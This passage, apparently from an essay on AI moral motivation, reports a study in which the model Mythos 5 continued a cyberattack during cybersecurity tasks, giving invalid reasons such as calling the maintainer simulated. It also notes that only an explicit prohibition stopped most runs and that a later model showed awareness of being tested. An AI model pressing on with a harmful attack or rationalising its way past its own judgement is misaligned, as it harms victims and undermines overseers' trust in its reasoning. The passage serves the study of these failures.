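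The goal may also have influenced the belief. For example, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid reasons that the researchers catalogued favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable models from the same developer did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. An agent that reasons like this may never come to believe that its goal is wrong.

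When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition therefore stopped the attack far more reliably than information about the victim did. The model may care more about instructions than about harm, or it may care about harm but have failed to apply that concern until the prohibition drew attention to it.

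The evidence can't distinguish between these explanations. It consists of the model's actions, answers and written reasoning, and the researchers couldn't verify that the answers and reasoning reflect what caused the actions. They studied only cybersecurity tasks and had little information about the model's training. They also can't say that later models have closed the gap, because although Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack in the replays, it showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment.

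A single case is still enough to show that a model which correctly says an act would harm someone won't always refrain from it, so developers can't assume that it will. The same case can't show that moral judgement never motivates, since a model might act on its judgement in most other situations. It can't refute strong internalism either, because an internalist can say that Mythos 5, like the amoralist, never sincerely judged the attack to be wrong. Further runs of the same experiment would give her no reason to change her mind.
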